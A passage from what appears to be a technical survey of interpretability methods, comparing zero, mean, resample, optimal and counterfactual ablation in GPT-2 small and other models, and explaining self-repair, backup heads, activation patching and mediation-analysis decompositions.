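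An ablation can raise this loss in two ways. Deletion removes information that the component normally supplies about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which later layers use because they still depend on the component and process whatever replaces it. A score meant to show what the component supplied should reflect only deletion.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to distinguish them. The classifier gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information is removed, a sensible output is 50% for each label, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

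The loss becomes finite if the classifier is normally only 99% sure. Deletion then gives a loss of 0.64, and inserting the output from the other input gives a loss of 4.50. Resample ablation picks each input half the time, so its average loss is 2.25 when the inputs are equally common. Spoofing accounts for 1.61 of that, more than two and a half times the 0.64 due to the missing information.

Spoofing can also create contradictions. If one head's output comes from a sentence about Charlie and David while every other component carries information about Mary and John, later layers receive a combination that no training text produced, and their activations may become incoherent. Resampling between IOI sentences adds another mismatch because the templates differ, so a position that holds a name in one sentence may hold a verb in another.

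### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024 as a way to reduce spoofing. It replaces the component's output with

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

The same constant goes in on every input, so it carries no information about which input the model is processing. They prove that no total ablation can have a smaller loss gap:

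1. Let g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))], the average loss when the constant a goes in on every input.
2. Any total ablation inserts some value R, which may be random but is independent of the input X. Learning that R equals a particular a therefore says nothing about X, and the expected loss in that case is g(a).
3. The ablation's overall gap is the average of these losses, Δ = E[g(R)].
4. By definition, g(a*) is the smallest value that g can take. An average of values of g cannot be lower, so Δ_opt = g(a*) ≤ E[g(R)] = Δ.

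R is constant for zero and mean ablation but varies for resample ablation, where the gap averages over good and bad replacements. Step 2 fails for counterfactual ablation because the replacement depends on the input, so counterfactual ablation can have a smaller gap than the optimal constant.

All total ablations remove the same information, which is everything the component provides about the particular input. If one produces a larger gap than ablation with the optimal constant, the missing information cannot explain the excess, which Li and Janson attribute entirely to spoofing.

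The proof assumes that a* is known. There is generally no formula for it, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. Gradient descent may stop at a value that is not the best, so the gaps they report are upper bounds on the true minimum, apart from sampling error.

The mean itself is optimal in a special case, where the model's output is linear in the component's output and the loss is a squared distance. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* offers an approximate formula for more general cases. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) is a study of pruning, the permanent deletion of units to make a network smaller, and it approximates the loss around each unit's normal activation by a quadratic curve. The best constant for a unit is then

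c* = Σ hₛaₛ / Σ hₛ − Σ gₛ / Σ hₛ

where aₛ is the unit's activation on input s, gₛ the slope of the loss there and hₛ its curvature. The formula requires the total curvature to be positive. The first term is an average that gives more weight to inputs on which the loss reacts sharply to a change.

For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 on nine inputs and 11 on a tenth, the slopes are zero, and the curvature is 1 on the nine inputs and 9 on the tenth. The mean activation is 2, but the best constant is 6, and using it instead of the mean cuts the approximate loss by 39%. The method uses the remaining loss as the unit's importance score and prunes the units with the lowest scores first.

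### Results on the IOI task

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small separately on IOI prompts.

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
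| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing the median component's output with the optimal constant raises the loss only about a ninth as much as replacing it with zeros. If the excess is all spoofing, most of a typical zero-ablation score reflects damage from the zeros rather than information the component supplied. Mean ablation does less damage, but two thirds of the loss it adds is still avoidable.

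The averages differ even more than the medians. The average optimal gap is 6% of the average zero-ablation gap and 9% of the average mean-ablation gap, which suggests that spoofing is worst among the components with the highest scores. For the median component, counterfactual ablation nearly matches the optimal constant, but its average gap is more than eight times the optimal average, so a minority of components must account for most of that difference.

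The correlations show that the choice of replacement also changes which components look important. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard for comparison because an edited sentence matches the original in most positions, which limits contradictions. Optimal ablation ranks components most similarly to counterfactual ablation. This supports optimal ablation only to the extent that counterfactual ablation is reliable, and its large average gap suggests that it also causes some spoofing.

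The choice of replacement matters more when researchers ablate many parts at once. They do this when testing a circuit, a small set of components and connections that they believe performs a task, because the test ablates everything outside the circuit. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections and searched for the best circuits of each size. On the IOI task, with 1,000 connections kept, optimal ablation gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation.

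Li and Janson also tested circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual IOI circuit's. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson argue that a circuit based on a detailed understanding of the model should be close to the best, so the other methods must make it look worse than it is. They assume that the manual circuit is good, which a forum post titled *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* disputes. The post reports that, under a more precise test, the IOI circuit reproduces the model's behaviour much less well than its discoverers found.

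To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, earlier researchers added noise to the words naming the subject and then restored one group of layers at a time. A final experiment replaced the noise with trained constants. With the prompt intact, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise lowered this to 12.3%, and the constants lowered it to 8.7%.

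When Li and Janson used constants as the replacement, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability. When they used noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average with constants and 7.0% with noise. The effect was therefore concentrated in fewer layers with constants, although both experiments restored the same layers of the same model.

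### What the best constant leaves open

Optimal ablation minimises spoofing but may not eliminate it. Li and Janson give the example of a component that normally conveys strong, exact information. If every possible output of a head corresponds to a specific person, there may be no value that means "unknown". Even the best constant would then pass false information to later layers, and we cannot tell from the measured gap how much.

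The constant can also carry correct information about the task. It is the same for every input, but the researcher has fitted it to the task. The answer to every IOI prompt is a name, so a constant that raises the scores of all names helps on every prompt. If a head did only that, its optimal gap would be close to zero, even though the model might fail without it. The optimal gap therefore measures what a component contributes by distinguishing between inputs within the task, and excludes anything it contributes equally to all of them. Changing the set of prompts can change the gap.

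A trained constant might even create an ability. Li and Janson acknowledge that it could activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task. They tested this by fitting constants around random circuits. On IOI, the random circuits had a loss of 2.723, compared with 0.176 for a circuit found by their search. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. Constants therefore cannot make arbitrary parts of GPT-2 small perform the tasks. The test is weaker evidence that they cannot activate a particular unused mechanism, because a random circuit would probably break that mechanism.

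One could instead prepare the network for removal by training it with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. Later layers then learn to treat zero as a sign that information is missing, so zero ablation measures deletion fairly well. But retraining produces a different model from the one under study, and dropout favors spreading the same work over many components. Removing one component would then have less effect because the others would compensate, as the backup name movers do, but more strongly.

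Optimal ablation can make the "component absent" score more accurate, but dividing a joint effect still requires a separate rule, such as the Shapley value, whichever replacement is used.

### How later studies choose a replacement

Optimal ablation has not become the standard. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it as a baseline but builds its evaluations on counterfactual inputs. It cites a general argument against using constants, which is that a component should take only values it would produce on some input. Counterfactual values meet this condition and optimal constants may not, though the combination of a counterfactual value with the rest of the original run may still not arise in any normal run.

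One drawback of counterfactual inputs, as Mueller and colleagues themselves point out, is that they largely define the task. If the edited IOI sentence replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different ability from producing the right name. Suitable edits are also hard to find for many behaviours. Li and Janson give the example of adding "not" to a sentence, which shifts every later word by one position, so the two sentences no longer line up. Replacing a component with a constant avoids this problem because it doesn't require a matching sentence.

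Other papers keep zero ablation and interpret it narrowly. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it to test whether a model's benchmark scores depend on certain heads. The practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper treats a large drop in score only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, and it leaves optimal ablation for future work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses zero ablation, but it calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check.

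Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines how language models learn from a few examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the relevant heads lowered accuracy on the shifted sums to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zeros, means or values taken from individual prompts. This agreement is good evidence that the effect comes from the heads rather than the replacement.

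A finding can depend on what replaces the removed component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits extracted from one band of inputs work better on that band than on others. Under resample ablation, they had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and under zero ablation it disappeared, reversing in two models. The study concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from real specialisation.

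The same replacement can also work in one model and fail in another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. When means replaced all other connections, a circuit of 512 connections scored 0.92 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.00 in a 3-billion-parameter one. Scores appear to become more sensitive to the replacement as researchers ablate a larger share of the connections, so a result for one head is more reliable than a result for a small circuit.

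### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even with a harmless replacement, the result would be hard to interpret, because a component that a function needs may not be specific to that function. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this on the MOS 6502, a processor whose workings engineers know completely. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari Video Game System used a nearly identical version. They simulated the processor and applied standard neuroscience methods to it, including lesions, in which researchers damage one part of a brain and observe which behaviour disappears.

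The simulated chip had 3,510 transistors and ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and recorded whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

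(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. A fault in one of them stops a game only if the game needs the operation it affects before the first frame. For 186 transistors, a fault stops only one of the three games. A neuroscientist might infer from this that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The results describe which operations the three programs use while starting up, and Jonas and Kording expect them not to carry over to other games.

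These lesions also inserted a value. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor's input high, which left the transistor permanently on. Holding it off instead would send different signals to the rest of the chip and could change some of the counts. But a shared adder would not be specific to Donkey Kong under either choice.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could control exactly which code the processor was running, for example by making it repeat one mathematical operation. Language model researchers are closer to this than neuroscientists are, because they can choose prompts freely. Still, it is difficult to write a prompt that exercises only one function of a head. An IOI sentence requires grammar and word recognition as well as name copying, so if the model fails on it when a head is removed, the head may have been supplying any of these.

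## How the rest of the network responds to a removal

As the name mover heads showed, a component's measured contribution depends on whether a researcher freezes the later layers or lets them recompute. Freezing them gives the component's direct effect, and recomputing them gives its total effect. With Y for the measured output:

direct effect = Y(normal run) − Y(component replaced, all others frozen)

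total effect = Y(normal run) − Y(component replaced, later ones recomputed)

Li and Janson's ablation scores are total effects. Apart from a final rescaling, the logits are the sum of what every component adds, so if a component's total effect differs from its direct effect, some later component must be adding more or less than it did before the removal.

### One attention head and one MLP layer

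In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) works out the difference for a small case, an attention head followed by the MLP layer of the same block. Let r be the residual stream after the head writes to it, η the vector the head adds, and g(r) the MLP's output. The function g includes the normalisation step, which rescales the stream to a standard size before it enters the MLP.

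1. In the normal run, the stream leaves the block as r + g(r).
2. If the researcher removes the head and freezes the MLP, it leaves as (r − η) + g(r).
3. If the researcher removes the head and recomputes the MLP, it leaves as (r − η) + g(r − η).

The second and third results differ by

Δ = g(r − η) − g(r) = −g′(r)η − R, with |R| ≤ Λ|η|²

where g′(r) is the slope of g at the normal stream, R is a remainder and Λ is a bound on the curvature of g.

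An invented example with single numbers instead of vectors shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the head adds 2 to a stream that already holds 2, and the MLP's output is g(r) = −r²/8.

| | Stream before the MLP | MLP adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Head removed, MLP frozen | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Head removed, MLP recomputed | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The head's direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0.5. The MLP offsets the other 1.5 by applying the same formula as before, which subtracts less because the stream is smaller.

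The slope at r = 4 is −1, so the first term of the formula is 2 and the remainder is 0.5. For a head a tenth as large, the first term would be 0.2 and the remainder 0.005. Later layers therefore respond nearly in proportion to what the researcher removes, as long as the removal is small.

The dependence is one-way, so removing the MLP doesn't change the output of the head, which runs earlier. Normalisation also makes a removal likely to affect any later layer. If the head's vector made the stream longer, removing it shortens the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains.

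Khemais also proves that editing a single component's weights gives exactly the same values throughout the network as replacing its activations, provided everything downstream recomputes. In small transformers trained on a synthetic task, predictions that treated components as independent got worse as the interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. The last 25 ablations did not confirm the sharp threshold between good and bad predictions that the first 14 had suggested.

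### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example of compensation is in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, backup heads compensated, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers suspected that dropout during training had caused this, since dropout encourages redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the logit of the token with the highest predicted probability. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

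For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because a removal should also harm later layers that use the missing output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the leading token's score, but lower it less when an attention layer promoting that token is removed.

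In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers subtracting less, so the name "Hydra" fits poorly there.

Two toy networks from the same paper show why the distinction matters. Both have an input u, a component w that copies it, and an output y = w + f. In the first network, f = −w, so f cancels w and y is always 0. In the second, f is 0 while w works and becomes u when w fails, so y is always u. Setting w to zero changes neither output, so the total effect of w is 0 in both networks. Its direct effect is u in both, although w never influences the output of the first network and supplies the entire output of the second. Removing f from the intact networks distinguishes them, because the output rises from 0 to u in the first and stays the same in the second.

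*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a 2024 paper by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda the most systematic study of self-repair to date. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Part of it came from normalisation, and part from a small number of late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed.

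A network can appear to repair itself after a removal even when its other components haven't responded. Khemais constructs cases in which several components push a score in the same direction and the researcher records only the score's sign. Suppose three components each contribute −0.5 and everything else contributes 0.5, for a score of −1. Removing one component gives −0.5, which has the same sign, so each component looks dispensable. Removing all three gives 0.5 and flips the sign. Recording the score itself would have shown each component's full effect, which is a reason to measure logits instead of accuracy when looking for self-repair.

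### Scoring heads after the primary heads are gone

If a backup does little until another component fails, a search that removes one component at a time from the intact network will miss it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove a version of this with a toy network whose output is

[q + (1 − q)b] w

where w is a fixed change to the logits, q is 1 while the primary component works and 0 once it is gone, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. While q = 1, the backup can take any value without changing the output. Its single-ablation effect and its gradient are both zero, exactly like those of a component with no role. Once q = 0, the backup supplies the whole of w.

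Their method, CoAx, therefore removes the primary components first. For each candidate head it measures how much the logits change when the researcher removes the head from the intact model, and how much they change when the researcher removes it from a model that already lacks the primaries. The score is the growth between the two:

score(u) = size(effect of u without the primaries) − size(effect of u with the primaries)

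"Size" is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token. A researcher can calculate it without a correct answer but has to supply the list of primaries. Apart from its sign, the underlying change in the head's effect is the interaction from the two-by-two table of base model and component, with the primary set as one factor and the head as the other.

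Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as primaries and the other 141 heads as candidates. They checked whether the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented ranked near the top. The AUC in the table is the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking the heads by | AUC |
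|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the primaries | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two removals (CoAx) | 0.941 |

Measuring heads' effects only in the damaged model helps, but heads that matter both before and after the damage still rank near the top. Subtracting each head's effect before the damage removes them from the top of the ranking. The AUC was similar for both replacement methods, at 0.974 with means and 0.961 with resampled values. Even so, the ranking does not cleanly separate backups from other heads. Its top eight heads include four of the documented backups, and its top twenty include about six.

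Two checks support the result. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups partly by removing the name movers, which might unfairly favor a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads using only the intact model, and CoAx reached 0.983 on it. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that were at a similar depth to the name movers and did about as much damage when removed. Removing these instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the backups emerge specifically in response to losing the name movers.

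Removing whole groups of heads at once shows the size of the interaction most clearly. These experiments used a simpler set of prompts and zero ablation, and the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name movers reduces performance by 0.28 while the backups are in place and by 1.30 − 0.30 = 1.00 once they are gone. Removing the backups reduces it by 0.30 with the name movers in place and by 1.02 without them. If the two groups count as two factors, their Shapley values are 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. The backups therefore get slightly more credit than the heads they back up, which is a fair reading of the table but poorly describes what happens on an ordinary sentence.

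Gong and colleagues also tracked what each group adds directly to the logit difference.

| Group | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gain 1.11 and the remaining heads gain 1.16, so about half of the compensation among attention heads comes from outside the documented backups. Together, the remaining heads lowered the right answer's score before the removal and raised it afterwards.

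To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. Freezing heads chosen by a gradient-based score reduced it by 1.36, even though none of them was a documented backup. The test therefore shows that a group of heads takes part in the repair, but it cannot single out the backups.

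The evidence is weaker outside this one circuit, because no other model has documented backups to check the score against. Across twelve further tests in GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of head, the CoAx score agreed in direction with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the CoAx-selected heads in addition to the main induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in addition to them. In five of the eight, it also did more damage than additionally removing the next-strongest induction heads.

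### Compensation as a standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this is misdescribed as compensation that starts when a component fails. In their account, later components already counteract the component's signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and ablating the component removes that counteraction. The MLP in the invented example behaves this way.

A single ablation cannot test the idea, because it gives only two measurements, and these could look the same whether a later component had switched on abruptly or had adjusted gradually as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the removal. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) to judge statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute.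 They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

In each model they found one or two neurons, the core, that account for 53–57% of the margin. They then set the core's activation to a chosen value v and expressed it as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements of a pair, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement is the input, and at λ = −1 it has its value for the other statement.

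Every standard ablation also falls somewhere on this scale, though the researcher usually doesn't know where. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

| Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. If the two activations were 4.2 and 3.8, the doses would be −20 and 20. Mean ablation is neutral on average when the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but not for every individual pair.

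At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later parts of the network contributed. Their units were "directions", each of which adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation. A single neuron is one example. They replaced a direction's activation with the value it took on the other statement, where the core had received the same dose, and recorded the resulting fall in the margin as its contribution E. A positive E supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. The proposed law is a straight line:

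E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, *own*, is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope, γ, is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens, while one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model has an intercept of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the intact model, the line gives a contribution of −0.79, which lowers the margin for the correct verdict. The contribution is −0.39 with the core neutral and about zero with the core reversed. Someone who compared only the first two states would see the neuron "recover" 0.40 of the margin, but with the core neutral it still lowers the margin, only by less.

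Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions are weak evidence about networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only directions whose vectors promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". They fitted each line to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict those at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model, and the median error was 9% of a direction's range.

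A direction was counted as fitting the law if its slope was reliably nonzero, even if the points lay far from the line. With one intercept for true and false statements together, the line explains less than a fifth of the variance for seven of the 68 directions. Separate intercepts improve the fit, bringing the median variance explained in each model to between 82% and 91%. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them successfully shows that the response is smooth, with no sudden switch, but a gentle curve might have predicted them as well. Khemais's formula also predicts a roughly straight line for small changes in any smooth network, so it is more informative that the line holds across the full range of values the core naturally takes.

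The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines. The law therefore doesn't cover a zero ablation like the one in the table, whose dose is −2 or 2. All the main experiments also use only one task and one output token. Ahmad and colleagues repeated the analysis on the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all seven as counterweights.

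Other results support the claim that the opposition exists before any ablation. Directions whose input weights align more closely with the vector the core writes tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But this alignment predicts a direction's ordinary contribution about equally well, so it isn't specific to compensation. The same directions also respond in the base versions of all four models, so instruction tuning did not create the response, although it often made it larger.

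### What each account implies about importance

The three name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference. Removing them lowers it by 0.28, or by 1.00 when the backups are also missing. Gong and colleagues take differences like these to mean that importance is conditional. A figure for a head's importance is incomplete without a list of the other components available, and an explanation of a behaviour should include the components that would take over.

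The dose law suggests a different interpretation of a small total effect. If another part of the network cancels some of a component's signal in every normal run, the direct effect overstates the component's net contribution, and the total effect, measured at a neutral dose, is the right measure of it. In the invented example, the head adds 2 to the output but causes the MLP to subtract 1.5 more than it otherwise would, so the head's net contribution is 0.5.

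A pure backup, by contrast, cancels nothing in the intact model, so the primary component's signal reaches the output in full. The total effect of removing that component is small only because the backup would then supply the same signal. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the layers that would compensate for its removal. The total effect is the right measure for predicting the result of a deletion, whether the other components cancel the signal or back it up. It also helps explain where the output of an ordinary run comes from when they cancel the signal, but it is misleading when they only back it up.

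The two accounts are compatible on the shape of the response. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average effect of ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The contribution of their toy backup, 1 − q, also rises linearly as q falls. In the terms of the dose law, a dormant backup is a counterweight whose intercept and slope happen to cancel at a dose of 1. It is hidden in the intact model because a measurement there gives only the sum of own and γ. Separating them takes a second measurement at another dose.

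CoAx and the dose law would pick out different components. CoAx compares the sizes of effects and ignores their direction, so it treats a neuron whose opposition shrinks from 0.79 to 0.39 as less important and ranks it lower, while the dose law counts the same neuron as a compensator. In GPT-2 small, roughly half of the gain came from heads outside the backup group, so a search for growing effects alone could miss much of the compensation.

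Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has a single explanation is less certain. They calculate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons they checked. But they replaced the core's value with another natural one, and they accept that deletion shrinks the stream and makes rescaling matter more. When Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers and held the rescaling fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth. That leaves about a fifth of the growth for normalisation to explain, which is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair has several sources.

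## Patching activations and the interaction those scores contain

An ablation removes a component from a normal run. Activation patching can also do the reverse, by putting the component's normal output into a run where the model lacks the information it needs. The two directions often give very different scores for the same component. The difference between the scores is the interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

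### Noising and denoising

Both directions use a clean prompt, a, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, a′, on which it does not. In the IOI task, a could be the sentence about Mary and John, and a′ the same sentence with three unrelated names: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to". In every run, the output Y is the score of "John" minus the score of "Mary", even though the corrupted sentence contains neither name.

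Let M(a) and M(a′) be the component's outputs on the two prompts. A researcher can combine them with the rest of the network in four ways.

| | Component's output from a′ | Component's output from a |
|---|---|---|
| **Model runs on a′** | Y(a′) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| **Model runs on a** | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a) |

Noising starts from the clean prompt:

1. Run the model on a′ and save M(a′).
2. Run the model on a, but replace the component's output with M(a′) and let later layers recompute.
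3. Calculate the fall in the logit difference, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt:

1. Run the model on a and save M(a).
2. Run the model on a′, but replace the component's output with M(a) and let later layers recompute.
3. Calculate the rise in the logit difference, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

Counterfactual ablation is also called noising. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe noising as a test of whether a component's clean output is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. They illustrate this with a circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a logic gate that outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

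| Gate | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 |

When a gate needs both inputs, A and B, corrupting A alone breaks it, but restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. When either input is enough, corrupting A alone has no effect, but restoring A alone makes the gate work again. A search that only corrupts or only restores single inputs will therefore miss both inputs to one kind of gate.

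Denoising also attributes the effects of earlier components to the component being patched. In another invented circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The neuron cannot produce its clean output without the head, but inserting that saved output restores the answer by itself because it already contains the head's contribution.

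The pair of prompts determines what patching in either direction can find. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates components that represent the language. Neither pair reveals a component whose output is the same on both prompts, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

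### The interaction inside a noising score

Mediation analysis is the branch of causal inference that divides an effect among the routes by which it travels. In its terms, Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising score the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising score the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

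INT is the interaction. Adding it to PIE cancels Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′), and what remains is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). Therefore

NIE = PIE + INT

Papers use these names differently. Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the NIE corresponds to the PIE as defined here, so readers comparing papers have to check the formulas.

INT has the same form as the interaction between a base model and a component. Its two factors are the component and everything that bypasses it, and each can be clean or corrupted instead of present or absent. All four combinations can run, whereas an adapter cannot run without a base model. But a component in the corrupted state still processes a real prompt inside a complete network, so these scores do not measure what it would do without that network.

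The total effect of changing the prompt divides into three parts:

Y(a) − Y(a′) = PIE + PDE + INT

The pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), measures the effect of switching everything except the component's own output. Noising assigns the whole interaction to the component, denoising assigns none of it, and the Shapley value would assign half.

### The route around every component

Researchers have usually mistaken a noising score for the effect that travels through the component alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace this mistake to a structure called a recanting witness.

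Suppose someone wants to know how much of a treatment's effect travels along one path. A variable that the treatment affects directly is a recanting witness if the chosen path runs through it and another path to the outcome branches off from it. To isolate the chosen path, the variable would have to pass on its treated value along one branch and its untreated value along the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes Avin, Shpitser and Pearl's general result that, in causal graphs without hidden variables, the effect along a path can be identified if and only if the path has no recanting witness.

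In a transformer, the residual stream entering layer 9 is such a variable. Head 9.9 and the other heads in layer 9 read it, and the skip connection carries it past the layer unchanged. The skip connection and the other heads form the bypass of head 9.9. An MLP layer also has a bypass because the stream continues around it, so no component of a transformer is the only route from the prompt to the output.

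A researcher can run a network on both the clean and corrupted prompts and combine the results, whereas a patient can't be both treated and untreated. Denoising combines them by using the head's clean output and leaving the bypass corrupted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that PIE equals the effect along the path through the component with the bypass blocked. That effect can therefore be measured in a transformer despite the recanting witness. The recanting witness does explain why noising measures something else. In a noising run, the bypass carries clean information. The head's output joins it in the residual stream, and later layers transform the sum nonlinearly, so the effect of changing the head's output depends on what the bypass carries.

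PIE can change with the choice of corrupted prompt, despite being called "pure", because it holds the bypass at its state on that prompt.

### When the interaction is small

Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the bypass, and Ψ the function that later layers apply to the resulting stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

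and

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature of Ψ)

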